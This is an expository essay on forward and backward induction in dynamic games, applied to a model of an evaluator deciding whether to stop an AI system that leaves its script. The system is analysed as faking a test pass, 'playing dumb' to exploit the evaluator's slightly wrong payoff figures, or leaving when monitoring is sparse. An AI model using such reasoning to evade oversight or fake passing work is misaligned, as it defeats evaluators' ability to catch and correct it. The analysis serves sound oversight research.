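A game in *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (Perea, 2010) shows how the combined rule works. Player 1 can take a payoff of 3 or enter a stage where both players choose at the same time. If he enters, he can get more than 3 only if he plays d and player 2 plays g, but g is always a bad choice for her. Under forward induction, she infers from his entry that he was counting on g and will play d, so she plays f. Under backward induction, she treats his entry as given and expects him to know that she won't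 play g. She therefore expects him to play c, so she plays e.

The combined rule also selects e, because it solves the simultaneous stage before taking earlier moves into account. In the game between Bob and Ann, by contrast, backward induction doesn't settle the second stage on its own. The combined rule can therefore use the payoff of 2 that Bob gave up, and it predicts that he enters and plays Right and that Ann plays Down. Past moves help to choose between continuations that backward induction leaves open, but they can't restore one that it has ruled out.

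Meier and Perea's results imply that backward rationalizability permits every outcome of forward induction. In 2021, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin wrote that it was an open question whether the same holds for games with uncertain payoffs. They conjectured that it does if the state set is common knowledge.

### Does backward induction discard evidence?

The main objection to backward induction is that it discards evidence, such as Bob's decision to give up a sure payoff of 2 to enter the second stage. Backward rationalizability permits Ann to respond as if he had entered by accident.

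Part of the reply is that the rule allows Ann to use the evidence but doesn't require her to. She may conclude that Bob entered in order to play Right. But if she initially gave some probability to a type that would make the surprising move, she has to update when she sees the move, like the observer who initially thought θ2 possible.

Another reason for looking only to the future, given in Perea's *Epistemic Game Theory* (2018), is that it can be impossible to keep believing that a player's past choices were rational. In the three-move game where following the script has a payoff of 3, for example, no belief would make the off-script action rational, but the evaluator can still believe that the system's next choice will be rational. Even where a rational explanation exists, it may be strained. In Perea's game with the payoff of 3, player 2 can explain player 1's entry only by supposing that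 he expected her to make a choice that is always bad for her.

Forward induction also requires more agreement among the players, who, in Perea's description, must all share the same ranking of strategies from most to least rational. If the first round of elimination in his game removes g but leaves another strategy that it should have removed, the forward procedure can end with player 2 choosing e instead of f. The backward procedure gives the same result in any order of elimination, and its predictions also hold under small disagreements about payoffs.

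These replies justify treating a slip as a possible explanation, but not ignoring an apparently purposeful move that gives up payoff. Becerril-Borja and Perea, in *Common belief in future and restricted past rationality*, propose a middle course in which players believe that the others will choose rationally in the future and, in a restricted sense, have done so in the past.

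## How can a tiny disagreement about payoffs undo the inference?

In the three-move game with known payoffs, an evaluator who uses forward induction stops the run because she can find only one explanation for the off-script action. The AI system must have been certain that she would let it continue, and it must be planning to take the gain. Following the script is worth 2 to the system, and the best off-script outcome is also worth 2, so leaving the script is rational only because these payoffs are equal.

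If the evaluator thinks following the script is worth slightly more than 2, she sees no reason for the system to go off script, so she loses her grounds for stopping the run. If the true value is slightly less than 2, the system might profit from her confusion. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin use this disagreement as their main counterexample in a 2022 paper, a slightly corrected version of their 2021 paper.

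### What each player thinks the others consider possible

In standard models, all players share one state set, and this is common knowledge. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin instead give each player a subjective payoff structure, which is an infinite list of levels. The first level is the state set she thinks is correct. The second is the state set she thinks each other player considers correct, the third is what she thinks they think about everyone else, and so on. She can be wrong at any level. For example, an evaluator might be right about what an AI system wants but wrong about what the system thinks she believes it wants.

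The levels must be consistent in one respect. The payoffs the evaluator considers possible for the AI system must be the same ones she thinks the system considers possible for itself. So when her figure for the system's payoff is wrong, she also believes the system would agree with it.

The structure limits what a player can come to believe at any point in the game, while her initial probabilities are part of her type. *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2026) makes the same distinction between persistent beliefs, which govern how a player updates throughout the game, and initial beliefs, which the player may abandon after a surprise. An off-script action can therefore make an evaluator reconsider a state she had dismissed, but not one outside her state set.

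A state may be missing because someone is unaware of it, as the Japanese commanders were of the reversing current. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin add that some people suspect they are missing something. An evaluator might believe that the system values outcomes in ways she hasn't listed, without being able to name one. A state can also be missing because nobody thinks to question an out-of-date document.

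Battigalli and Siniscalchi proposed the closest earlier method in 2003. It also restricts what players may believe, but it makes those restrictions common knowledge, so it doesn't suit cases where one player is wrong about another's restrictions. In a later summary, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin say their work aims to relax common knowledge of the limits on how players update. Zuazo-Garin lists the newest version, *Misspecified Information in Dynamic Games*, as submitted.

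### The evaluator's figure is 2.1 and the true figure is 1.9

Suppose the developer's early documents described a small training bonus for finishing quickly. The evaluator read them and puts the value of following the script at 2.1. The developer later dropped the bonus and added a small penalty for closing a task with only a routine patch, so the true value is 1.9. The evaluator believes that 2.1 is common knowledge. The system has access to her notes, so it knows both the true value and her mistake.

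Piermont and Zuazo-Garin write the two figures as 2 + 1/n and 2 − 1/n, where n is any positive whole number. In the story, n is 10. As n grows, both figures approach 2, and the game approaches the one in which everybody agrees on the payoffs.

```
AI system
 |-- follows the script
 |       evaluator's account ....................... (2 + 1/n, 0)
 |       true payoffs .............................. (2 - 1/n, 0)
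 |-- goes off script
      Evaluator
       |-- stops the run ........................... (0, 0)
       |-- lets it continue
            AI system
             |-- takes the gain .................... (2, -1)
             |-- finishes in her interest .......... (1, 1)
```

This looks to the evaluator like the earlier game in which following the script was worth 3. The system is guaranteed 2.1 if it follows the script and gets at most 2 if it doesn't, so round 1 removes every strategy that goes off script.

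If the system leaves anyway, forward induction doesn't restrict what she expects next. She may let it continue because she expects a system capable of one senseless move to make another and finish in her interest. She may equally stop it because she expects it to be more sensible next time and take the gain.

The system can follow this reasoning. It knows that she might respond either way, and nothing in the procedure tells it which response to expect. If it is confident enough that she will let it continue, it does best to leave the script and take the gain, which is worth 2 to it instead of 1.9. If it is less confident, it stays on script. Forward induction now permits three outcomes:

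- the system follows the script, and the payoffs are 1.9 and 0;
- the system leaves the script and the evaluator stops it, and both get 0;
- the system leaves the script, the evaluator lets it continue, and it takes the gain, for payoffs of 2 and −1.

When everybody agreed that the payoff was 2, only the first outcome was possible. The system still never finishes in the evaluator's interest, because at the last choice it prefers a payoff of 2 to a payoff of 1. If she lets the run continue, she is hoping for an ending that the system will not choose.

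Backward rationalizability still gives a single outcome. The evaluator's mistake about the value of following the script doesn't affect the last two moves, so she still stops the run. The system expects to get 0 if it goes off script and 1.9 if it doesn't, so it follows the script.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin call it a classic insight that forward induction refines backward induction, meaning that it permits only outcomes that backward induction also permits. In their example, however, forward induction permits two outcomes that backward rationalizability forbids, so this relationship depends on the players agreeing about the set of possible payoffs.

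Piermont and Zuazo-Garin say the first player can "play dumb". When everyone knows the payoffs, a player can't gain from a move that the others consider irrational. A small disagreement about payoffs makes this possible, because a move can look irrational to the observer and still benefit the player. In an AI evaluation, the system would go off script because the evaluator could see no motive for doing so.

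### What the system has to know

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin work through only the case above, but their method also covers variations on it. In one variation, the system doesn't know about the evaluator's mistake and thinks that she too uses 1.9. It would expect that if it left the script, she would conclude that it was about to take the gain and would stop the run. So it would follow the script, and her mistake would do no harm.

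In another variation, the evaluator has the right figure, 1.9, but the system wrongly believes she uses 2.1. It may then leave the script because it believes she might let it continue. She can explain the action, so she stops the run, and both get 0. Although they agree about the payoffs, this one error about her belief is enough to make an off-script action possible.

A third variation shows that giving a state zero probability differs from leaving it out of the state set. Suppose the evaluator's state set contains both 2.1 and 1.9, but she initially gives 2.1 probability one and 1.9 probability zero. Round 1 removes the off-script strategies only for the type with 2.1. For the type with 1.9, going off script and taking the gain is a best choice if it is at least 95% sure that she will let it continue. When she sees the off-script action, she must therefore conclude that she faces the 1.9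 type, expect it to take the gain, and stop the run. The system foresees this and follows the script.

Her initial probabilities are the same as in the main example, but there is again only one predicted outcome. Conversely, removing 1.9 from her state set restricts her possible beliefs but allows more outcomes. *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward‐Induction Reasoning* (2026) reports a related effect for sequential games in general, where adding restrictions on players' beliefs can either enlarge or shrink the set of predicted paths of play.

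### Why one prediction breaks and the other holds

A prediction is robust if it rules out nothing that remains possible in models arbitrarily close to the one assumed. This property is called upper hemicontinuity. To measure closeness, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin treat each payoff state as a set of numbers attached to the endings of the game. Two state sets are close if every state in each is near some state in the other. The evaluator's set and the true set are each 1/n away from the benchmark, the game in which everybody agrees on 2.

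Forward induction fails the test because it rules out one outcome in the benchmark but allows it for every n, however large. In that outcome, the evaluator lets the run continue and the system takes the gain. Someone who relied on the benchmark would therefore rule out an outcome that even the smallest disagreement about payoffs makes possible.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin trace the failure to two facts that cause it only in combination. First, the set of histories a rational player could reach can change abruptly. At exactly 2, going off script is a best choice for a system that is certain it can continue, but at any value above 2 it isn't a best choice for any system. Second, forward induction constrains beliefs only at histories that a rational player could reach, so when the off-script history drops out of that set, the evaluator's beliefs there are no longer constrained.

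The tie makes the forward-induction prediction more precise in this game, although ties usually make predictions vaguer because an indifferent player might choose either action. Here the tie keeps the off-script action just barely rational, so the evaluator has to explain it, and the only available explanation leads her to stop the run.

Backward rationalizability has no such weak point, because it applies the same condition at every history. The evaluator must expect the system to continue as some remaining strategy would, whether or not a rational system could have reached that history. Backward rationalizability's predictions are robust to small errors in any part of a player's model, including her state set, her initial beliefs and her view of other players' models (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, Proposition 3).

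The proof goes through the rounds of elimination one at a time. In outline, each round works as follows:

1. Take a series of models that approach the benchmark, and suppose that some strategy survives in all of them. In each model, some beliefs make that strategy a best choice.
2. Pick out a part of the series along which those beliefs approach a limit. Payoffs change continuously, so the strategy is still at least tied for best under the limiting beliefs.
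3. Check that the limiting beliefs are allowed in the benchmark. Each model in the series imposed the condition about future play at every history, and the previous round has already passed the same test, so the limiting beliefs satisfy the benchmark's condition too. The strategy therefore survives in the benchmark.

Forward induction fails at the third step. Suppose the evaluator believes that a system that has gone off script will finish in her interest. In every model with a figure of 2 + 1/n, she may hold this belief because no condition applies to it. The belief stays the same as n grows, so the limit is that same belief. But in the benchmark a condition does apply at that history, and the belief violates it.

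Proposition 3 covers only small errors. In the benchmark, the system values the deeper repair at 1 and the faked pass at 2. If the evaluator thought the system valued the repair at 3, backward induction would lead her to let the run continue, and the system would then fake the pass. Her prediction would be wrong, even though it would be robust to small errors. But to make this mistake she would have to overestimate the value of the repair by at least 1, whereas a difference of a thousandth can undo the forward-induction argument.

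Similar discontinuities occur in other models where people infer a type from conduct. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) studies a long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived opponents. The opponents don't know whether the player is strategic or committed to always acting the same way, and a strategic player can often benefit from that doubt. They may also be unsure how the signals they see relate to the player's actions. If they mistakenly doubt that commitment explains those signals, even a vanishingly small doubt can remove the benefit completely. The error has a different source in the three-move game, but in both cases a minor flaw in the observer's model determines whether past conduct has any effect on later play.

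### Disagreements that straddle the threshold

The result in the three-move game depends on whether each figure is above or below 2. The table covers the four combinations for figures close to 2. In every row, the system knows the evaluator's figure, and she believes that her figure is common knowledge. The second row comes from Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, and the other three follow by the same steps.

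| Evaluator's figure | True figure | Can she explain an off-script action? | Could the system gain by leaving? | Outcomes under forward induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | Above 2 | No | No | Follows the script |
| Above 2 | Below 2 | No | Yes, if she lets it continue | All three |
| Below 2 | Above 2 | Yes, and she stops the run | No | Follows the script |
| Below 2 | Below 2 | Yes, and she stops the run | Only if she let it continue, which she won't | Follows the script |

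The size of the disagreement is a poor guide to whether it matters. An evaluator who says 3 when the truth is 2.1 makes a harmless error of 0.9, but if she says 2.001 when the truth is 1.999, an error of only 0.002 makes the prediction fail. The direction of the error also matters, because only overestimating how much the system gains from following the script can cause this failure.

If the evaluator's figure is exactly 2, she can still explain the off-script action, so she stops the run. If hers is above 2 and the true figure is exactly 2, the prediction fails only for a system that is completely certain she will let it continue.

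The counterexample depends on a tie, which limits what it proves about evaluations in general. In this game, an arbitrarily small disagreement can undo the inference only when the agreed figure is exactly 2. If both parties put the figure near 2.5, a disagreement of 0.2 changes nothing, because both figures stay above 2. An evaluator who knew that the payoffs were well away from this threshold could ignore the smallest errors.

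However, exact ties may be less unusual in AI evaluation than they sound. In the story, the routine patch and the faked pass are both worth 2 because the grader gives full credit to any run that passes the tests. A pass-or-fail grader would tend to produce such ties, and small bonuses or penalties elsewhere in training would then determine which side of the threshold the system fell on. The problem also remains once the figures have moved off the tie. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin point out that all three outcomes remain possible in every model close enough to the one with the disagreement. If the figures were 2.08 and 1.93 instead of 2.1 and 1.9, the analysis would be the same.

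A known rate of random stops moves the threshold but does not remove it. In the earlier example, a 1% rate moves it from 2 to 1.98. Figures of 2.001 and 1.999 are then both above the threshold, so the disagreement is harmless. A disagreement between 1.99 and 1.97 was harmless when the threshold was 2, but the two figures are now on opposite sides of it, so the prediction fails.

The evaluator can protect herself better by allowing for error in her own figure. Suppose her state set includes every value from 2 to 2.2, and she doubts nothing else about the payoffs. She can then explain an off-script action as the choice of a system whose figure is exactly 2 and that was certain it would be allowed to continue. She expects that system to take the gain, so she stops the run. The true figure, 1.9, is outside her set, so she is slightly wrong about the type, but her response is right. A system that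 knows how she reasons will therefore follow the script. A range from 2.05 to 2.15 would not help, because it includes no value at which leaving the script makes sense.

Adding other kinds of states can undo the benefit. If she also allows for a type that values the deeper repair at 3, she again has a defensible reason to let the run continue, under either forward or backward induction.

### How confident the system would have to be

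The counterexample establishes that an off-script action is possible, and the payoffs show how much confidence the system would need before taking one. Leaving the script and taking the gain is worth 2q, where q is the system's estimate of the chance that the evaluator lets it continue. Following the script is worth 2 − 1/n. Leaving is better only if

2q > 2 − 1/n, which means q > 1 − 1/(2n).

The system gains at most 1/n. If the evaluator stops the run, the system loses the 2 − 1/n it could have had. The evaluator always loses 1 when the system takes the gain.

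| n | Evaluator's figure | True figure | Most the system can gain | Confidence it needs | Evaluator's loss if it takes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | above 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | above 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | above 0.95 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.01 | 1.99 | 0.01 | above 0.995 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.001 | 1.999 | 0.001 | above 0.9995 | 1 |

In the story, the system would risk 1.9 to gain 0.1, so it would need odds of better than 19 to 1 that the evaluator will let it continue. Forward induction doesn't supply such odds, because it allows her to respond either way. A system that therefore put q at one half would value leaving at 1 and stay on script. As the disagreement shrinks, the confidence the system needs in order to leave approaches certainty.

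So the result shows what an evaluator can't rule out, but not how likely it is, because rationalizability only sorts outcomes into possible and impossible. If she learned that her figure might be slightly wrong, she would lose an argument that off-script actions can't happen, but she would have no reason to expect many of them.

The system could get its confidence from elsewhere, such as the evaluator's record. Suppose she has let 97 of the last 100 off-script runs continue, and the system takes 0.97 as its estimate. Leaving the script is then worth 1.94, so the system should leave if the true figure is 1.9. On average it gains 0.04 per run, while she loses 0.97. If the true figure is 1.99, the same record doesn't make leaving worthwhile. The smaller the disagreement, the more reliably the evaluator has to let off-script runs continue before a system can gain by leaving the script.

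## Which small errors do the two kinds of reasoning survive?

An evaluator can be slightly wrong about an AI system in several ways. She may have the right list of payoff states but the wrong odds on them. The list itself may be wrong, as it was when she put the value of following the script at 2.1 but the true value was 1.9. Or she may misunderstand the rules of the interaction, such as which actions are possible and who can see them. The two kinds of reasoning differ in which of these errors they survive.

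| What is slightly wrong | Forward induction | Backward rationalizability |
|---|---|---|
| Initial beliefs, within a fixed state set | Robust | Robust |
| The state set, or beliefs about another player's state set | Not robust | Robust |
| The rules of the game | No guarantee | No guarantee |

### Wrong odds on the right list

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove the first entry for forward induction in their Proposition 2. They hold a player's whole subjective payoff structure fixed and vary only her initial beliefs, including her beliefs about other players' beliefs. Forward induction then never rules out a strategy that it permits under arbitrarily close beliefs. They suspected specialists already took this result for granted, but they knew of no earlier proof.

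The earlier case, where the evaluator's state set included both 2.1 and 1.9, fits this result. She stopped the run even though she gave 1.9 zero probability, and she would do the same if she gave it 0.1% or 10%. Her response can change only if 1.9 is removed from the state set.

This is because forward induction has a player consider every type in her state set, even those she gives zero probability, when she decides which histories a rational system could reach. If the set stays fixed, so do the reachable histories, and she must look for a rational explanation at the same points however the probabilities change. When one player's set contained only 2.1 and another's only 1.9, there were no odds to get wrong, so the failure came entirely from the sets.

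Wang reaches a similar conclusion starting from weak rationalizability, under which players begin the game believing in one another's rationality but may abandon that belief after any surprise. Forward induction is stricter about when they may do so. Wang proves that when the state set is common knowledge, at least one of the strategies that forward induction predicts is still weakly rationalizable for any beliefs close enough to the ones assumed. The proof takes slightly altered beliefs and constructs a way of revising them that is also consistent with forward induction.

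According to Wang, the 2026 version of Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's paper proves the same robustness to errors in initial beliefs, but its definition of a type includes the beliefs that a player will never give up. Wang puts those beliefs in a structure that is separate from the type and known to everyone, so the theorem doesn't cover disagreements about them.

### Why not consider every possible type?

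If the trouble comes from states missing from the evaluator's list, she could add more states. In the earlier example, allowing for every figure from 2 to 2.2 restored the right response. But if she adds enough states, forward induction no longer rules anything out.

Suppose she thinks following the script is worth 2.1 to an ordinary system but also allows for two unusual types. Training has rewarded both for opening unfamiliar files, so each would rather leave the script and be stopped (worth 1) than apply the routine patch (worth 0). The first type values the faked pass at 2 and the deeper repair at 1, while the second values the faked pass at 1 and the deeper repair at 2. Both will leave the script whatever they expect her to do.

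If she initially gave both types zero probability, she must conclude from an off-script action that she faces one of them. Forward induction doesn't determine which, so she may stop the run or let it continue. The table compares this state set with some smaller ones.

| Systems she considers possible | Reasons she can find for leaving the script | Response under forward induction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system, script worth 2.1 | None | Either |
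| Ordinary system, script worth anything from 2 to 2.2 | It was sure of being allowed to continue, and will take the gain | Stop |
| Script worth 2.1, plus the type that prefers the faked pass | It likes opening files, and will take the gain | Stop |
| Script worth 2.1, plus both unusual types | One reason for each ending | Either |

So she gets a definite answer only if she can find at least one reason for the action and all the reasons she finds lead to the same response. She won't get one if the list is too short to supply a reason, or so long that it supplies reasons for different responses.

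The extreme case is a rich state set, which contains, for every strategy of every player, a state in which that strategy is best whatever the others do. Then, for every way a player could continue after a surprising move, there is a type that would have made the move and continued that way. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin state in Corollary 1 that forward induction then permits exactly the same strategies as interim rationalizability, their general name for rules that require players to believe in one another's rationality only at the start of the game.

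1. Penta (2012) and Chen (2012) showed that in dynamic games with a rich state set, no rule that excludes more than interim rationalizability is robust to errors in initial beliefs.
2. Forward induction is robust to those errors, by Proposition 2.
3. Forward induction therefore can't exclude any more than interim rationalizability does.

By the same argument, backward rationalizability is also robust (Corollary 2). With a rich state set, all three rules therefore make the same predictions. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin take this as a reason not to assume richness in dynamic games, since it makes dynamic modelling "a mostly redundant tool". A long list of states does no harm in a game where everyone moves once, simultaneously, because a state that a player gives zero probability doesn't affect what she does, but in a dynamic game she may give that state positive probability after a surprise.

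An evaluator with a long list of possible types can still learn from an off-script action if she has some idea how common each type is. Suppose that out of every 1,000 systems she expects 970 ordinary ones, 20 that leave the script to fake a pass and 10 that leave it to make the deeper repair. Of the 30 that leave the script, 20 fake a pass, so p = 2/3. Letting the run continue is then worth −1/3, and she should stop it. If the 20 and the 10 were swapped, continuing would be worth +1/3. She reaches her conclusion by ordinary probability, and it depends entirely on her estimates. She needs forward induction only for actions she gave zero probability, and with a rich state set it can't help her there.

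### Small doubts that settle a prediction

Wang traces the idea of a robust prediction to two papers about games with slightly uncertain payoffs, one by Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine (1988) and one by Eddie Dekel and Fudenberg (1990). Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz obtained the best-known negative result in 2007, for simultaneous-move games with rich state sets. They showed that any action a rational player might take becomes the only rational action after some slight change in beliefs about beliefs. A rule that excludes one of these actions therefore isn't robust, because in some nearby situation the excluded action is the only rational one.

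In one of Wang's examples, player 1 can stay out, which gives each player 2, or enter. If he enters, each player chooses Left or Right without seeing the other's choice. If the choices match, each gets 3. Otherwise, player 2 gets 0, and player 1 gets ω if he chose Left and −ω if he chose Right. Player 1 knows the value of ω. At the start, each player believes that ω is 0 and that the other believes this too.

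If 0 is the only value anyone considers possible, player 1 has three reasonable options. He can enter and choose Left if he expects Left, enter and choose Right if he expects Right, or stay out if he thinks the two are equally likely, because entering is then worth only 1.5.

Now let the state set also include ω = 4, although both players still start out sure that ω is 0. If ω were 4, entering and choosing Left would be best for player 1 whatever player 2 did. This possibility can affect play even when neither player believes in it.

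1. Player 1 knows that ω is 0 but thinks player 2 is sure it is 4. He expects her to choose Left, so he enters and chooses Left.
2. Player 2 is sure that ω is 0 but thinks player 1 has the mistaken idea in step 1. She expects him to choose Left, so she chooses Left too.
3. Player 1 thinks player 2 reasons as in step 2, so he enters and chooses Left, and so on.

Each step moves the mistake one level further from the players' beliefs about ω itself. After enough steps, their beliefs agree with the original assumption to as many levels as anyone could check, yet Left remains the only rational choice. Wang shows that the strongest robust prediction, meaning the one that excludes the most, is that player 1 enters and both choose Left.

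Adding ω = −4 to the state set undoes this, because the same chain of reasoning now also works for Right. A player 1 who thinks player 2 is equally likely to follow either chain will stay out. Each of player 1's three strategies is therefore the only rational one under some beliefs close to the original ones, so no robust prediction can exclude any of them. Wang notes that these three states fall short of Penta's condition for richness, so forward induction can exclude nothing even when the state set is far from complete.

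### Robust but sometimes indecisive

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove a version of the Weinstein and Yildiz result for forward induction. Their Theorem 1 starts from a game in which the state set is common knowledge and each player has one of finitely many types. For any outcome that forward induction permits in this game, there is a series of slightly different models that approach the original, and forward induction permits only that outcome in each of them.

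Unlike Penta and Chen, they don't need the original state set to be rich. An evaluator can have a short list and think the system has one too, but think the system believes hers is rich. Any payoff structure has close neighbours of this kind, because one can copy, say, its first hundred levels of belief and make the next level rich. The extreme types that start the chain of reasoning then appear only in the players' beliefs about what others think, where they barely change the model.

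So if forward induction leaves an evaluator with two possible outcomes, she can't choose between them on the grounds that her model is nearly right, because for each outcome there is a nearly identical model that permits only that one. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin caution that the theorem doesn't imply that forward induction usually gives a single answer, since their three-move example has three possible outcomes in every model close enough to the one with the disagreement.

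No such theorem holds for backward rationalizability, as the game with states θ1 and θ2 shows. In that game, the mover has a reason to advance only in θ2. If he advances, an observer who started out certain of θ1 may either go down or advance herself.

We need to check whether a small change to the model could leave going down as her only permitted response. In any model close enough to this one, every state resembles either θ1 or θ2 and has the same best strategy for the mover as the one it resembles. There are two cases.

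- If the observer gives any positive probability to states like θ2, she becomes certain of them when the mover advances, so she must advance too.
- If she gives them no probability, the surprise leaves her free to choose either response.

She may therefore advance in every nearby model, and no nearby model requires her to go down. The usual proof that no stricter rule could be robust requires a nearby model that permits only the response in question, so the proof fails for going down. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin leave open whether some stricter rule would be equally robust. They conjecture that a robust rule with a theorem like theirs, if one exists, must combine elements of forward and backward induction.

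In the same game, a robust prediction can still be indecisive. An observer gets a definite instruction if she gives θ2 a one-in-a-million chance, but not if she gives it no chance. Robustness allows the prediction to become vaguer when that chance falls to zero, but not narrower. An evaluator who relies on backward rationalizability is safe from small errors about payoffs, but after a real surprise she may have several permitted responses and no guidance on which to choose.

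### Assumptions that can only sharpen the prediction

Some added assumptions are safe, as a defender of forward induction can point out, but others aren't. Adding the "lady's choice" convention, for example, changed the prediction from Bob entering to Bob staying out. An analyst who had left out the convention would have ruled out the outcome that occurs.

*Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward‐Induction Reasoning*, published in *Econometrica* in March 2026, proves that added assumptions can remove predicted paths of play but never add any, provided they concern only the players' initial beliefs about one another's types. An evaluator who trusts her state set but not the odds she assigns can therefore apply forward induction without specifying any odds. The paths it permits include every path that could arise under any particular initial beliefs, so learning more about those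 beliefs can only rule paths out.

The example with the two unusual types follows this pattern. Without odds, the evaluator could stop the run or let it continue. Once it was common knowledge that she expected 970, 20 and 10 systems of the three types, she could only stop it. Deleting a state differs from setting odds because it also limits what she can believe after a surprise. When she deleted 1.9 from her list, the number of predicted outcomes rose from one to three. The theorem therefore covers an evaluator who is unsure how common each type is, but not one whose list omits the type of system she is facing.

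Another option is to relax only the assumptions that are in doubt. Wang does this with the game in which a strong or weak sender chooses beer or quiche and a receiver decides whether to fight. In the standard version, it is common knowledge that the receiver doesn't know the sender's type. Wang allows for the possibility that the receiver does know, though the players initially believe that he doesn't.

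A receiver who knows the sender's type fights weak senders and leaves strong ones alone, whatever they have for breakfast. A sender who thinks the receiver knows her type therefore has the breakfast she prefers. A receiver who doesn't know the type, but thinks the sender believes he does, takes beer as a sign of strength and quiche as a sign of weakness. A weak sender who expects this response has beer, because she gets a payoff of 2 for beer without a fight and only 1 for quiche with a fight.

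When fewer than half of senders are weak, the strongest robust prediction is that both types have beer and that the receiver would fight only someone who had quiche. The intuitive criterion selects the same outcome, but Wang reaches it without assuming that the players share knowledge of an equilibrium, an assumption Cho and Kreps themselves warned about. In this case, allowing a small doubt gives independent support to a forward-induction conclusion, but that support depends on which doubt Wang allows, and a rich state set would remove it.

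### Doubts about the rules

The guarantee for backward rationalizability covers errors about payoffs and beliefs. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin still assume common knowledge of the rules, meaning who moves when, what each player can do and what each player sees. Backward induction depends heavily on what each player sees, because working back from the end of a game requires knowing which moves later players will have observed.

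Antonio Penta and Zuazo-Garin studied doubts about observation in a 2022 paper, and Wang extends their work to cases where a player might see only part of what the other has done. In one of Wang's examples, player 1 chooses U, M or D and player 2 chooses L, C or R. U with L gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 2, M with C gives them 2 and 4, and D with R gives them 1 each. Every other combination gives both nothing. If it is common knowledge that they choose at the same time, each player can justify any of the three actions.

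Suppose both players believe they are choosing at the same time, but this isn't common knowledge. Player 1 might move first, with player 2 able to tell whether he chose U. By backward induction he would then choose U, and she would reply with L. This possibility spreads through beliefs about beliefs as ω = 4 did, and the strongest robust prediction is U and L. If either player might move first, the prediction allows U or M for player 1 and L or C for player 2. So the prediction depends on which moves might have been visible, even though both players are sure at the start that none is.

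In this example the doubt makes the prediction more precise, but an error about observation can make a backward-induction prediction wrong. In the three-move game where following the script is worth 1.9 to the AI system, the evaluator might notice only a share v of off-script actions. If she stops only the runs in which she notices one, leaving the script and taking the gain is worth 2(1 − v) to the system, which is more than 1.9 when v is below 5%.

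The prediction that the system follows the script therefore survives occasional lapses in monitoring, since even at v = 50% leaving it is worth only 1. The prediction fails if the system expects almost nobody to be watching. An evaluator who assumed that she sees every move would not discover this by checking her payoff figures. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over the open internet connection was also an error about the rules, because it concerned what Claude was able to do.

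### Inferring a type from a long record

An evaluator may be able to examine hundreds of earlier runs instead of a single surprising move. In standard models, a long record lets a player build a reputation, but Vong finds that inferences from such a record are fragile too.

Vong's main example is a firm that sells to a long series of customers. In each period the firm chooses high or low quality while the customer chooses an expensive or a cheap product. If the customer buys the expensive product, the firm gets 2 for high quality and 3 for low. If the customer buys the cheap one, it gets 0 for high quality and 1 for low. Customers want the expensive product only if the quality is high. They can't see the firm's choices, but they can see a public record of good and bad results. Suppose high quality leads to a good result 80% of the time and low quality 40% of the time.

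If customers know that the firm simply maximises its profit, it can average at most 1.5 in any equilibrium, even if it is very patient. If they think there is any chance, however small, that it is committed to high quality, a patient firm can get close to 2 in every equilibrium by providing high quality until customers come to expect it.

Now suppose customers wrongly believe that a committed firm would get good results 81% of the time. A firm that always provides high quality actually gets them 80% of the time. Over a long record, a success rate of 80% fits an uncommitted firm that happened to provide high quality better than it fits the committed firm customers have in mind, so they stop believing the firm is committed. Vong proves that the benefit of reputation then disappears and the most a patient firm can expect falls back to 1.5. The same holds however small the error is, as long as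 the firm is patient enough. An evaluator would make this mistake if she overestimated how often a trustworthy system passes a noisy test.

How much a small error matters depends on the length of the record. With exactly 80% good results, a record of 100 periods favours the uncommitted explanation by only about 1.03 to 1. After 10,000 periods the ratio is about 25 to 1, and after 30,000 it is about 15,000 to 1. If customers expected 80.1% instead of 81%, the record would have to be about 100 times as long to have the same effect. In Vong's theorem, the firm becomes patient before the error shrinks, so the record is always long enough for the error to matter. An evaluator with a few hundred test runs and an error of one percentage point would hardly notice the effect.

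Reputation also survives if customers consider a type of committed firm whose expected results the real firm can match, even if those expectations are wrong. Suppose they consider a firm committed to providing high quality 60% of the time, and they make the same one-percentage-point error about its results. They then expect good results 64.6% of the time. The real firm can match that rate by providing high quality 61.5% of the time, so its record will look to customers like that of a committed firm.

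## Do people read surprising moves this way in experiments?

Human evaluators could use forward or backward induction, but they may not reason in either way. Since about 1990, researchers have tested what people do when another player turns down a safe payoff or departs from expected play.

### A computer that passes up a sure payoff

In one of these tests, a computer made the surprising moves. Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016), in *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, had 50 University of Groningen students who knew little or no game theory play 48 short games each, in eight rounds of six. The students and the computer took turns opening trapdoors under a falling marble, and each side's goal was to steer it to the bin that held the most marbles of its own colour.

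The researchers programmed the computer to make the best response to some plan that the participant might have. They told participants this, and also that the computer didn't learn from earlier games. In four of the six games the computer moved first, and it often continued when backward induction would have had it stop. Participants therefore knew that every surprising move was a best response to some plan, but they had to work out which plan.

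Each side had up to two choices, and could end the game or continue. Two of the games differed only in the computer's payoffs:

| How the game ends | Computer's payoff, Game 1 | Computer's payoff, Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer stops at its first choice | 3 | 2 |
| Computer stops at its second choice | 2 | 3 |
| Participant makes a poor last choice | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the computer continues at its first choice in Game 1. It has given up 3, so it can't be planning to stop later for 2 and must be aiming for 4. Under forward induction, the participant should continue too, because she can then make a good last choice. In Game 2, the computer has given up only 2 and may be planning to stop later for 3, so under forward induction she should stop at once. Under backward induction, she should stop at once in both games.

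At first the results seem to favour forward induction. Of the 50 participants, 42 continued at least as often in Game 1 as in Game 2. In a similar pair of games, 47 continued at least as often in the game where forward induction required it as in the other.

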